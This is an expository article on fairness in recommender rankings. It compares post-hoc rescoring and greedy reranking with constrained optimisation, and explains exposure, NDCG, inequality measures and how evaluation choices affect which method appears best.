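# Accuracy and fairness in ranked recommendations: adjusting scores afterwards compared with constrained optimisation

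## How recommendation lists are made, and where fairness can enter

A recommender system picks a short list of items for one user from a catalogue too large to browse. The items can be songs, products, news stories, job adverts or people looking for work. Each item has a provider (the artist, seller, publisher, employer or applicant) who benefits when users see it. Most systems estimate how relevant each item is to the user and put the items with the highest estimates at the top. This serves users well if the estimates are good. But the ranking doesn't take into account how attention is divided among providers, so users may almost never see some providers' items.

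Researchers have proposed many ways to make recommendation lists fairer. The methods that need less computation adjust the scores, or reorder the list, after the model has run, while those that need more produce the list by solving an optimisation problem that includes both accuracy and fairness. Comparing them requires knowing how a list is made and how researchers usually measure accuracy and attention.

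### From catalogue to list

A recommender estimates a score for each pair of user and item, and the user's list consists of the items with the highest scores (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021, *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*). Sorting the items by this estimate, the base score, and keeping the first *k* gives the top-*k* list.

A large platform has too many items to run its best model on each one, so it works in stages. *OneTrans-V2* (ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A retrieval stage selects thousands of candidates from a catalogue of around a billion items. A pre-ranking stage cuts these to hundreds using scores that take little compute, and a fine-ranking stage orders the rest using much richer information about each item. All of this has to finish within a few hundred milliseconds. The industrial blueprint in *TGR* (2026)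 also has a final reranking stage, which, unlike the earlier stages, considers the items on the list together. Reranking is the natural place for a fairness correction that doesn't change the trained model.

A correction made at that stage must be fast, because the earlier stages have already used most of the time budget. It can also only reorder the items it receives, so if retrieval has dropped every item from a small seller, the correction cannot restore them. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) makes the broader point that the quality, diversity and score distribution of the candidates all limit what a later correction can achieve.

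Some platforms have begun to replace the stages with a single generative model. At the streaming service Yandex Music, the model in *Gryphon-v2* (2026) replaced more than 15 candidate generators, the pre-ranker and the final ranker, and active users rose by 1.41% in a live test. The model still generates candidates and then ranks them, so there is a scored list to adjust. In most deployments, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), generative recommenders only supply the candidates for a conventional ranker, so the staged description still applies.

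### DCG, NDCG and exposure

People look at the top of a list more than at the bottom. They also click more on higher places when relevance is the same, a tendency known as position bias. The standard way to model it gives each position $j$ a discount

$$v_j = \frac{1}{\log_2(j+1)},$$

which is 1 for the first place, 0.631 for the second, 0.5 for the third and 0.431 for the fourth. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) multiplies the relevance of each item by the discount of its position and adds up the results. If $s_{(j)}$ is the score of the item in position $j$, then

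$$\mathrm{DCG@}k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{(j)}\, v_j .$$

Some authors replace $s$ with $2^{s}-1$, which gives extra weight to very relevant items. The plain version is easier to reason about. Normalised DCG divides by the DCG of the best possible order, the ideal DCG or IDCG:

$$\mathrm{NDCG@}k = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}.$$

It lies between 0 and 1, and a list in the ideal order scores 1.

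Exposure uses the same discounts but leaves out relevance. An item in position $j$ has exposure $v_j$, and the exposure of a group or a provider is the sum over its items. A group's exposure can then be reported as a share of the total or as an average per item. If a system draws its lists at random, exposure is the expected value over those lists. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, caution that the field has not settled on one definition of exposure, and that the measures in use differ in how much weight they give to position.

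Four items are enough to illustrate all of this. Items a1 and a2 belong to group A, and b1 and b2 belong to group B. They are listed below in order of base score.

| Position | Item | Base score | Discount (exposure) | Contribution to DCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 2 | a2 | 0.8 | 0.631 | 0.505 |
| 3 | b1 | 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| 4 | b2 | 0.5 | 0.431 | 0.215 |
| Total | | 2.9 | 2.562 | 1.970 |

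The DCG is 1.970. Group B has 41.4% of the total score but receives 36.3% of the exposure (0.931 of 2.562 units). Its average score per item is 29% below group A's, and its average exposure per item is 43% below.

No other order of these items has a higher DCG, and the reason also shows what a fairness correction costs. Take an item with score $s_a$ in position $j$ and an item with a lower score $s_b$ further down, in position $k$. Swapping them lowers DCG by exactly

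$$(s_a - s_b)(v_j - v_k).$$

Both factors are positive, so every swap away from the sorted order lowers DCG. This is the basis of the Probability Ranking Principle, an old rule of information retrieval that items should be ordered by their probability of relevance. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) shows that the principle holds for any discount that falls with position. The loss is small whenever the two scores are close. Exchanging a2 and b1 lowers DCG by 0.1 × 0.131, or 0.013, to 1.957. The new list has an NDCG of 0.993, and B's share of exposure rises to 41.4%.

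An NDCG of 0.993 is a larger loss of accuracy than it appears. The list has so few items, with such similar scores, that even reversing it completely gives an NDCG of 0.878. NDCG can therefore only vary between 0.878 and 1, and a loss of 0.01 or 0.02 is a noticeable part of that range.

NDCG also depends on what counts as relevance. If relevance means the base scores, the original list has an NDCG of 1 because it is sorted by those scores, and any correction can only lower it. If it means what users later clicked or bought, the original list usually scores below 1, and a corrected list may score higher.

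### Small gaps in score, large gaps in attention

Singh and Joachims give the best-known illustration. A site shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men above all the women. The two groups' average relevance differs by 0.03, yet the men receive an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims put the women's shortfall at 30%, which roughly matches the absolute difference between those averages, but the women's exposure is about 45% lower than the men's.

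If the site instead placed all three women above all three men, keeping each group in its own order, the men's advantage in exposure would pass entirely to the women, and DCG would fall by only 1.1%. When scores are this close, a large shift in exposure can have little effect on accuracy. Much of the optimism about correcting rankings with little loss of accuracy rests on cases like this, and it should fade as the gaps between scores widen.

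How unequal the outcome looks depends heavily on the assumed discount. An appendix to *Fair ranking* (2022) describes a gig platform with four workers, scored from 0.92 down to 0.89, where attention halves with each place. The top two then receive four times the exposure of the bottom two. With the logarithmic discount, the ratio would be 1.75. In this example, all four workers are equally good, and their scores differ only because of bias in past data. Correcting the ranking would therefore not give the employer worse workers, but NDCG computed from the base scores would still fall.

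Better prediction would not remove the problem, because a list has to put one item above another even when the two are equally relevant. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) gives this as the main reason for judging a system by the average exposure it gives items over many randomly drawn lists.

Field evidence supports the idea that position matters. According to *Product Returns and the Value of Search Prominence* (2024), Ursu (2018) used hotel rankings that Expedia had randomised, and found that rank affected which hotels people inspected but not whether they bought once they had inspected one. A hotel low on the page therefore loses bookings because few people inspect it. In an experiment with survey participants, *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products* (2024) compared Amazon's original result pages with pages in random order. Amazon's own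 brands drew far more orders in the positions Amazon had chosen for them than in random order, and independent sellers could otherwise have had those positions.

Recommendation lists can also disadvantage providers that are neither small nor unpopular. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) examines Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off work shifts. Workers save job templates as favourites, and the app notifies them when an employer posts a shift from one. Ranking templates by the predicted chance that a worker would save them concentrated exposure on popular templates with few openings and gave too little to employers with unfilled shifts. In a simulation calibrated to Timee's data, 57.6% of job-seeking workers found work per round under this ranking. Fixed caps on each template's exposure raised the figure to 64.2%, and a rule that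 adjusts eligibility based on recent postings and unfilled places raised it to 70.0%.

Timee then ran the adjusted rule live in Aomori prefecture from 12 January to 11 February 2026, with neighbouring Iwate as the control. Matches rose, and fewer templates went almost unseen. Only one prefecture was treated, so a local event could explain part of these changes. Workers in Aomori also became more likely to save the templates they saw, apparently because the same ones came up less often. The base score predicted saving, which was not the platform's real aim, and departing from the base-score order improved the recommendations for both sides.

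Inequality can also build up over time. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) describe in *Fair ranking* how early exposure brings an item clicks and sales, which raise its estimated relevance and so bring it more exposure. Pitoura and colleagues cite listening records from 330,000 users of one music service, in which female artists made up 25% of what people played. A recommender that learns from such records will tend to reproduce that proportion.

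Two cautions apply to every exposure figure. First, the logarithmic discount assumes that people read a single list from top to bottom, and many services no longer show one. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, analysed the gaze of 87 people choosing films from rows that they could swipe sideways, the layout that Netflix and Spotify use. Attention fell down the page much as it does in web search, but it did not follow the familiar pattern along the rows. Second, exposure measures the opportunity a platform gives providers, which Patro and colleagues caution is not the same as benefit. An employer who discriminates will pass over a candidate at the top of the list, and a news story shown a day late has lost most of its value.

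### Fairness to whom

Item fairness concerns how exposure is spread over individual items, and provider fairness concerns how it is spread over the parties that own them. Equal exposure for items can mean unequal exposure for providers. Suppose providers A and B have two equally relevant items each, and the system gives every item the same exposure. Each provider gets half. If A then uploads a copy of one of its items, each of the five items gets a fifth of the exposure, so A's three items get 60%. *Fair ranking* uses this case as an example of how some fairness rules reward manipulation. A rule that allots exposure directly to providers would avoid this weakness, but its designers would have to decide whether a shop with a thousand products should get more exposure than a shop with two.

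User fairness concerns the quality of recommendations rather than exposure. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) restates the usual definition, that an ideally fair system recommends equally well for all users or groups of users. User fairness matters even to someone who cares only about providers, because every correction made for providers reduces the relevance of some user's list. A system can spread this loss across many users or concentrate it on a few, and average NDCG will not show the difference.

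Fairness can also be required within each list or only in total over many lists. The second requirement, called amortised fairness, is much easier to meet because an item ranked too low for one user can be ranked higher for the next. Each of these notions has several competing measures, and the choice of measure affects which method looks best.

### When fairness enters, and how the list is chosen

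Surveys usually sort fairness methods by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the data. For example, *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026) replaces users' ratings with percentiles before any model is trained on them. In-processing, or fairness in training, adds the fairness goal to the objective used to train the recommender. Post-processing, or post-hoc reranking, takes the recommender's scores as given and reorders the list.

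Zehlike and colleagues point out that post-processing can guarantee a group a given share of visibility in the list that users see, whereas training for fairness gives no such guarantee on new data. They add that American law may forbid an intervention at the point of decision, so the choice of stage is partly a legal one. The stages can also be combined. For example, the percentile method can feed a model whose lists a post-processing method then corrects.

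The simplest way to set the final order of a list is rescoring, which adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each base score and sorts again. Greedy reranking fills the list one position at a time, taking into account the items already placed. An optimiser searches over whole rankings, or over probabilities of rankings, for the most accurate one that meets a fairness requirement, or for the best balance of accuracy and fairness. *DeGRe* (2026) describes a similar divide in reranking for accuracy alone, where some systems revise the scores and sort, while others generate many complete lists and pick the best. Picking among complete lists gives better results, but the computation required limits its use in real time.

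A method can be both post-hoc and based on optimisation, although the literature often treats these two questions as one and contrasts "post-hoc" methods with "optimisation" methods. Singh and Joachims present one of the standard constrained optimisers, which is post-hoc because it takes relevance scores as given, whatever model produced them. FairRec is also post-hoc, and *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* classes it as post-processing. It allocates places in users' lists among providers as if dividing up indivisible goods. FairDual, in the same review, uses optimisation during training to raise the exposure of the worst-off providers.

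If a fairness-trained model beats an ordinary model with a simple bonus added to its scores, the advantage might come from the earlier intervention or from the better search, and the result alone doesn't show which. An experiment can isolate the optimiser's effect by giving it the same candidates and base scores as the simpler method.

### The Pareto frontier and the price of simplicity

Such a test also has to compare rankings on both accuracy and fairness. A ranking is Pareto-optimal if no other available ranking is fairer without being less accurate, or more accurate without being less fair. The Pareto-optimal rankings together form the Pareto frontier.

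Rampisela and colleagues use three invented models to show why one should not simply average fairness and accuracy scores. Model A is the fairest, model B is the most accurate, and model C is closest to the middle of the frontier, the point that weights both goals equally. Yet A has the highest average, at 0.55, compared with 0.50 for C. The two scores have different ranges, and an average does not show how much of each was attainable.

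In the four-item case, the order a1, b1, a2, b2 gives group B 41.4% of exposure with a DCG of 1.957. The order a1, b2, a2, b1 gives B the same share, because B's items still stand second and fourth, but its DCG is only 1.917. There is no reason to choose it on these two measures. A crude correction that promoted the wrong item from group B would produce this second order, losing about 2% of the attainable DCG without making the list any fairer.

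An exact optimiser can avoid that waste because, by design, it finds a ranking on the frontier for the given scores, discounts and fairness requirement. A bonus or a greedy rule may fall short of the frontier. The case for the more complex method therefore depends on how much more accuracy it preserves at the same level of fairness. If the simpler method already reaches the frontier, the extra computing time and engineering don't improve the list, but if it falls well short, users get worse recommendations than necessary.

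## Measures of fairness, and what makes a comparison of methods valid

Comparing how much accuracy two methods preserve at the same level of fairness requires a measure of fairness, and the common measures often disagree. Some depend only on the worst-off provider, while others depend mainly on how much exposure the top providers receive. Papers also use the name NDCG for two different quantities. A comparison can therefore favour either method depending on which fairness measure and which definition of NDCG it uses, and readers rarely notice these choices.

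### The common measures

Let $e_j$ be the exposure of provider $j$ summed over all users' lists, $M$ the number of providers, $\bar e$ their average exposure, and $p_j$ provider $j$'s share of the total. The same formulas work for individual items.

The exposure gap is the difference between the average exposures of two groups:

$$\text{gap} = |\bar e_A - \bar e_B| .$$

In the four-item list from the previous section, sorted by base score, the averages are 0.815 for group A and 0.465 for group B, so the gap is 0.350. This gap is easy to explain and to write into a constraint, but it doesn't measure differences within a group. A group in which one provider has 50 units and the other has none has the same average as a group in which both have 25.

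Equal exposure is not always the aim. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, ask for exposure in proportion to merit, which they take to be predicted relevance. For every pair of items $i$ and $j$ with relevance $r_i$ and $r_j$,

$$\frac{e_i}{r_i} = \frac{e_j}{r_j}.$$

A single list can rarely satisfy this rule, because the position discounts are fixed whatever the scores are. Biega and colleagues therefore apply it to totals over a series of rankings. They measure unfairness as $\sum_i |A_i - R_i|$, where $A_i$ and $R_i$ are the attention and relevance that item $i$ has accumulated, on a common scale. If $A_i$ is the item's share of exposure and $R_i$ its share of the total score, the four-item list has an unfairness of 0.160. Half of that comes from item a1, which has 31% of the total score but 39% of the exposure. The weakness of this measure is that it takes merit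 from the recommender's own scores. If those scores are too low for a provider, the provider's target exposure is too low as well.

Max-min fairness considers only the worst-off provider, and a higher value of $\min_j e_j$ is better. The Gini index considers every pair of providers:

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |e_i - e_j|}{2M^2\,\bar e}.$$

It is 0 when all providers have equal exposure and $1 - 1/M$ when one provider has everything, although some authors rescale it so that the maximum is 1. Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread:

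$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j ,$$

with a maximum of $\ln M$ when all shares are equal.

The last common type of measure compares the shares with a target distribution $q$ that the platform chooses, such as shares proportional to relevance or to catalogue size. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

which is 0 when the shares match the target. If the target is equal shares, the divergence is simply $\ln M - H$, so it ranks methods exactly as entropy does. With any other target the ranking can change, even though the lists are the same.

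A small example shows how much the result can depend on the measure. Suppose two methods each distribute 100 units of exposure among four providers. Method X gives them 33, 33, 33 and 1, so one provider gets almost no exposure. Method Y gives them 55, 15, 15 and 15, so one provider gets more than half.

| Measure | Method X | Method Y | Fairer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest exposure (max-min) | 1 | 15 | Y |
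| Gini index | 0.240 | 0.300 | X |
| Entropy | 1.144 | 1.183 | Y |

Gini and entropy both summarise the whole distribution, and papers often use them interchangeably, but here they lead to opposite conclusions. Neither is wrong, but entropy falls more sharply when a provider has almost nothing, so a platform has to decide whether it cares more about that or about one provider's dominance.

### An index with an adjustable emphasis

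Economists have an inequality measure that makes this decision explicit. The Generalized Entropy Index has a parameter $\alpha$ that sets which end of the distribution counts most:

$$G(\alpha) = \frac{1}{M\alpha(\alpha-1)} \sum_j \left[\left(\frac{e_j}{\bar e}\right)^{\alpha} - 1\right].$$

The formula is undefined at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, so the index takes its limits there, which are $\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \ln(\bar e/e_j)$ at 0 and $\ln M - H$ at 1. The index is 0 under perfect equality and grows with inequality. It is more sensitive to providers with very little exposure when $\alpha$ is low, and to those with a great deal when $\alpha$ is high. At $\alpha = 0$, the index is 0.596 for method X and 0.186 for method Y, so Y is much fairer, but at $\alpha = 2$ it is 0.154 for X and 0.240 for Y, so X is fairer. Only values at the same $\alpha$ are comparable, because the scale changes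 with $\alpha$.

*Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, from November 2026, applies the index to eight fairness methods, four that act in training and four that are post-hoc. The researchers ran them with two base recommenders on three datasets: games on Steam, video games on Amazon, and beers on the review site BeerAdvocate. The providers are the publishers, brands and breweries, and a provider's exposure is averaged over its items in users' top-20 lists. Each method had to keep about 90% of the base recommender's NDCG.

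On Steam and Amazon, the fairest method was the same at all four values of $\alpha$ tested (0, 0.5, 1 and 2), with either base recommender. On BeerAdvocate, it changed with $\alpha$ for both recommenders. The order of the lower-ranked methods was less stable. The study examines pairs of methods in detail for Steam with the base recommender SASRec, which predicts a user's next choice from the sequence of earlier ones. Of the 28 pairs, 12 changed order between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 2$. Seven of these reversals appeared in all five training runs, four in four runs, and one in a single run.

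Much of this instability comes from providers with no exposure. The logarithm at $\alpha = 0$ is undefined for them, so the researchers added a tiny amount to every provider's exposure, $10^{-12}$ of the average. On Steam, with 42 providers, each provider without exposure then adds $\ln(10^{12})/42$, or about 0.66, to the index. In the run for which the study reports these counts, SASRec on its own left 23 providers without exposure, and they account for about 15.1 of its score of 15.4. FOCF and FairDual, which both act in training, left none and one respectively, and 9 of the 12 reversals involve one of these two methods. At $\alpha = 0$ the index is therefore close to a count of unseen providers multiplied by a constant that depends on the arbitrary amount added, and a plain count would be easier to interpret. Changing the added amount from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$ of the average reversed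 the order of FOCF and the reranker PMMF.

This is one instance of a wider problem. In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) notes that researchers often introduce fairness measures without establishing which lists score best and worst, how scores are distributed in practice, or when the formula cannot be computed.

The index also splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them:

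$$G_{\text{total}} = G_{\text{between}} + G_{\text{within}} .$$

The between-group part is the value the index would have if every provider had its group's average exposure. If the providers with 55 and 15 units under method Y form one group and the other two form a second, the group averages are 35 and 15. At $\alpha = 1$, the between-group part is 0.082, or 40% of the total of 0.204. A bonus for every item from the second group could close the gap between the groups, but the inequality within the first group would remain.

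How much of the inequality lies within or between groups depends on how the researchers group providers. Grouping them by catalogue size usually left most of the inequality within groups, while grouping them by the number of past interactions with their items often made the between-group part much larger, especially on Steam. The same lists can therefore seem to need a group-level correction under one grouping but not the other.

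The study ends with a case in which the analysis changes the choice of method. On BeerAdvocate with SASRec, FairRec has the lowest Gini index, at 0.666. ElasticRank, a rescoring method from *Understanding Accuracy-Fairness Trade-offs in Re-ranking through Elasticity in Economics* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), has 0.683. But a platform worried that a few breweries get too much exposure would use $\alpha = 2$, where ElasticRank's index is 20% lower than FairRec's (1.56 against 1.95). FairRec is the better choice at $\alpha = 0$ (0.89 against 1.22), the setting for a platform concerned about breweries that users hardly ever see. At $\alpha = 2$, most of the remaining inequality under ElasticRank was within groups, so a further bonus for small or little-known breweries as a group would not address most of it.

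Ordinary measures already disagree here, since entropy also puts ElasticRank ahead. The index adds a connection between that disagreement and a stated concern. The study doesn't measure inequality among the smallest breweries, which a fairness policy might be most intended to help, because the researchers merged 614 breweries with fewer than ten beers each into one artificial provider before computing anything. This left 637 providers.

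### The two meanings of NDCG

Papers take the relevance in NDCG from one of two sources, the first of which is user behaviour. Researchers hide part of each user's history, generate a list, and count an item as relevant if it appears in the hidden part. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) labels items this way. It also trains its post-hoc correction to keep this NDCG high, using a smooth approximation to sorting because sorting has no useful gradient.

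The other source is the recommender's own base scores. Biega and colleagues treat the original ranking as the ideal and divide the new list's DCG by the original's. Xu and colleagues do the same and average the ratio over users.

In the four-item list, whether swapping a2 and b1 lowers or raises NDCG depends on how relevance is defined. If relevance means the base scores, the swap lowers NDCG slightly, to 0.993. If relevance means what the user went on to choose, and the user chose only b1, the swap raises NDCG from 0.5 to 0.631 because b1 moves from third place to second.

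When NDCG uses the base scores as relevance, any change to the sorted order lowers it, unless the change only reorders items with tied scores. If a paper uses this version and reports a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, the trade-off follows from the definition, and only the size of the loss is informative.

Reranking sometimes, though not often, improves fairness without reducing accuracy on held-out behaviour. Rampisela and colleagues applied three fairness rerankers to four recommenders on six datasets. In their published scores, held-out NDCG rose in 6 of the 72 combinations, and the Gini index improved in all six. On the video dataset QK-video, for example, one reranker raised a recommender's NDCG from 0.009 to 0.011 and lowered its Gini index from 0.472 to 0.235. In five of the six cases the original NDCG was 0.031 or lower, so the recommender was finding few relevant items and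 reordering its list could do little harm to accuracy. On the music dataset Lastfm, the same reranker reduced the same recommender's NDCG from 0.245 to 0.181.

Held-out behaviour is itself biased, because users mostly choose from what a platform shows them. An item that the old system rarely showed has few recorded choices and usually counts as irrelevant, which lowers the measured accuracy of any correction that promotes neglected items.

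NDCG computed from the base scores is the right measure for testing whether an optimiser searches better than a simple reranker, because it is the optimiser's objective. Testing whether users benefit requires NDCG computed from held-out behaviour. If an optimiser beats the reranker on the first measure but not the second, its search is better, but the base scores are too inaccurate for users to benefit.

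### Comparing at one point, or at equal accuracy or fairness

The simplest way to compare methods is to run each one once and report its accuracy and fairness. This shows which method is better only if one is better on both. On the joke dataset Jester, Rampisela and colleagues' best recommender had an NDCG of 0.525 and a Gini index of 0.738. Three rerankers changed these figures as follows.

| Reranker | NDCG (higher is better) | Gini (lower is better) |
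|---|---|---|
| Greedy Substitution | 0.524 | 0.735 |
| Borda Count | 0.350 | 0.506 |
| COMBMNZ | 0.265 | 0.520 |

Borda Count beats COMBMNZ on both measures. The table doesn't show whether Borda Count is better than Greedy Substitution, which hardly altered the lists. A stronger setting of Greedy Substitution might reach the same Gini index with a higher NDCG. The largest loss was half of the recommender's NDCG. *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier* (2025), which first reported this experiment, calls that loss reasonable in exchange for the gain in Gini, but many platforms would disagree.

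Comparing methods at the same accuracy makes the comparison more valid. *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking* (2018) reports how many more providers appear in users' lists when NDCG is allowed to fall by 5%. It defends this allowance because people rate inconsistently, which limits how precisely accuracy can be measured (a limit sometimes called the magic barrier). But while inconsistent ratings make a single user's accuracy score unreliable, a 5% fall in the average over thousands of users can still be a real loss.

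Xu and colleagues are stricter and tune methods to keep about 99% of the original NDCG, because they consider a loss within 1% commercially acceptable. Even so, accuracy is only loosely matched. Three of their seven baselines are exempt from the target because they could not balance accuracy and fairness. Among the rest, NDCG ranges from 0.976 to 0.992 on Steam with lists of five. On the business-review dataset Yelp, also with lists of five, ElasticRank is slightly fairer than P-MMF but slightly less accurate (0.991 against 0.993). P-MMF could be the fairer method if their accuracy were exactly equal.

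*Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* has the same difficulty at its 90% target. The researchers matched the methods on validation data, but the match did not fully hold on the test data. On BeerAdvocate with LightGCN as the base recommender, FairRec kept 86% of the original NDCG and the reranker CPFair kept 91%. FairRec had the best Gini index in this setting, but part of that advantage may come from the extra accuracy it gave up. Another problem is that, for each method, the researchers chose the configuration closest to the 90% target. Several configurations may land near 90%, and the closest is not necessarily the fairest.

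One can instead fix fairness and compare accuracy. Biega and colleagues describe both versions as optimisation problems, one with a minimum level of quality and the other with a maximum level of unfairness. They chose to set a minimum quality because people find quality measures easier to interpret. When a law or company policy sets the fairness requirement, however, matching methods on fairness is more useful because it shows how much accuracy each one keeps while meeting that requirement.

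Two methods that match on one fairness measure can still differ greatly on another, as X and Y do. Short lists also make exact matching difficult. In the four-item example, group B's share of exposure can take only six values, so if the target lies between two of them, each method must overshoot or fall short. A method that overshoots gives up accuracy to provide more fairness than the target requires, so the comparison understates its performance.

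### Whole frontiers and unequal tuning

A single matched point can also mislead because the order of two methods may differ at a 1% loss and at a 5% loss. Researchers can avoid this by running each method at many settings, from almost no correction to a very strong one, and plotting the frontier of Pareto-optimal results. If one method's curve lies above the other's throughout, the comparison doesn't depend on the operating point. Xu and colleagues report such a result for ElasticRank on Steam, which is better evidence than their table at 99%.

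The fairness axis needs some caution. It shows a score called EF, which averages a family of fairness measures, from those that emphasise the most favoured groups to those that emphasise the least favoured. Averaging means the reader doesn't have to choose among the measures, but it also hides disagreements between them. The measures also use the summed base scores of the items shown from each group, not exposure by position, so moving an item from tenth place to first doesn't change them.

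A frontier depends heavily on how thoroughly each method was tuned. A method run at fifty settings has more chances to produce a good point than one run at five, and when results are noisy, some of those points will be good by luck. Choosing the best points on the same data used for the final scores makes this worse. Xu and colleagues state the ranges over which they tuned ElasticRank's two parameters but give none for the baselines, so readers cannot tell whether the baselines were tuned as thoroughly. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* takes the search ranges from each method's original paper, which is more even-handed, but those ranges may also differ in breadth.

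This matters particularly when researchers compare a simple bonus with an optimiser. The bonus has one number to set and runs in moments, so testing a hundred values takes almost no time, while a slow optimiser may get only a handful of trials. But researchers who have designed an optimiser have little incentive to spend a day improving the bonus they hope to beat. A fair test would report results with the same number of trials for both methods, and also with the same computing time.

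### Distance to the frontier

Frontiers are hard to use for ranking many methods. Rampisela and colleagues reduce each result to one number, the Distance to the Pareto Frontier (DPFR). They build the frontier from the held-out data, starting with lists as relevant as that data allows. An algorithm then repeatedly replaces the most frequently recommended item in some user's list with one that has had little or no exposure. It records accuracy and fairness after each replacement and stops when recommendations are spread as evenly as possible across items. A weight between 0 and 1 sets a reference point on the resulting curve, with 0.5 giving the midpoint. A recommender's DPFR is the straight-line distance from its accuracy and fairness scores to that point, so lower is better.

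Their October 2026 analysis tests how robust this is. The replacement algorithm doesn't guarantee the true frontier, and checking every possible list is impractical for real data. With 100 items and lists of ten, checking the lists for a single user would take about 323 years at 100,000 lists a minute. The researchers therefore drew 100 tiny samples from each dataset, with at most five users and five items, and checked every combination. The algorithm found the exact frontier in at least 93% of the samples on every dataset. This is reassuring, but such small samples reveal little about errors that might build up over thousands of users. Calculating only 6 or 12 points of the frontier, instead of hundreds or thousands, left the order of the recommenders almost unchanged. On the largest film dataset, it cut the time from 76 minutes to under 3.

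DPFR and a simple average of the accuracy and fairness scores gave different best recommenders in 29% of cases across datasets and pairs of measures. With artificial recommendations, built to cover the full range of accuracy, they differed in 74%. Averages tend to follow whichever score varies more, and among real recommenders that is usually fairness.

These figures show that the choice of summary matters, but they cannot show that DPFR is right, because there is no independent standard for the correct balance between accuracy and fairness. The result also depends on using straight-line distance. Adding the shortfalls in accuracy and fairness instead would make DPFR rank recommenders exactly as the average does. The method so far covers only fairness among individual items, not among groups or providers.

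DPFR is also limited for comparing rerankers because its frontier assumes perfect knowledge of what users will choose. On Lastfm, the frontier starts at an NDCG of 1, while the best of the 16 recommenders and reranked versions reached 0.261. Most of that gap is prediction error, which no reordering of the same candidates could remove. A frontier calculated from the base scores would be more useful here, because the distance to it is exactly the accuracy or fairness that a simple method loses by searching less thoroughly.

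### Showing that two methods are equally good

A simple method can be the better choice even if it performs slightly worse than an optimiser, as long as the difference is too small to justify the optimiser's extra work. Researchers often support the claim that two methods perform about equally well by reporting no significant difference, but a small or noisy experiment will show no significant difference between almost any two methods.

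*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026), which compares search rerankers with and without a reasoning step, uses a test designed to show equivalence. The researchers first choose a tolerance, then run two one-sided tests on the results paired by query. One test is meant to rule out that the first method is worse by more than the tolerance, and the other to rule out that it is better by more than that. They call the methods equivalent only if both tests succeed.

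They set the tolerance at 0.05 for both NDCG and fairness. That would be far too large for most comparisons of fair rerankers, since a method with an NDCG of 0.95 could count as equivalent to one with 0.99. When the dispute is over a loss of 1%, the tolerance has to be a small fraction of 1%.

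## Rescoring and greedy reranking

Rescoring and greedy reranking methods take little computation and leave the trained model unchanged, but otherwise have little in common. Some guarantee a group a minimum number of places at every point in the list, while others raise the scores of neglected items without guaranteeing where those items rank. In published tests, the loss of accuracy ranges from almost nothing to more than half of the recommender's NDCG.

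### A bonus followed by a sort

The simplest form of rescoring adds a constant $\beta$ to the base score of every item from a disadvantaged group:

$$s'_i = s_i + \beta\, g_i ,$$

where $g_i$ is 1 for items in the group and 0 for the rest. A popularity penalty works in the same way. It subtracts $\lambda n_i$, where $n_i$ measures how often users have already seen or chosen the item. Either way, the running time is that of a sort, about $n \log n$ steps for $n$ candidates. A fixed bonus never changes the order within a group. A popularity penalty can, but it needs no group labels.

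Neither method guarantees any particular level of exposure. In the four-item list from earlier, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 for group A and 0.7 and 0.5 for group B, a bonus for group B has these effects:

| Bonus | Resulting list | B's share of exposure | NDCG (base scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | a1, a2, b1, b2 | 36.3% | 1.000 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | a1, b1, a2, b2 | 41.4% | 0.993 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | b1, a1, a2, b2 | 55.9% | 0.956 |
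| 0.3 to 0.4 | b1, a1, b2, a2 | 58.6% | 0.945 |
| Above 0.4 | b1, b2, a1, a2 | 63.7% | 0.919 |

Raising the bonus from 0.11 to 0.19 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.19 to 0.21 increases B's share by 14 percentage points. The same bonus might have no effect for another user whose scores lie further apart. A platform therefore has to find the right bonus by testing values on many lists, and repeat the tests whenever retraining changes the scale of the scores.

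The table also lacks the useful order a1, b1, b2, a2, which gives group B 44.1% of exposure with an NDCG of 0.983. No fixed bonus produces this order, because b2 needs a bonus of more than 0.3 to pass a2, and a bonus that large also moves b1 above a1.

The adjustment can also depend on the score. Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, describe a method developed at LinkedIn that replaces each person's score with its percentile among the scores of past candidates from the same group who had a positive outcome. A woman who scores higher than 80% of the women who had a positive outcome gets 0.8, and men are compared with men in the same way. Among candidates who go on to have a positive outcome, the new scores then have the same distribution in every group, so any cut-off selects the same proportion of these candidates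 from each group, a property called equality of opportunity. A further transformation, identical for all groups, returns the scores to their original scale in case other systems use them. The platform can adjust the strength of the correction with a weight between 0 and 1 that mixes the adjusted score with the original.

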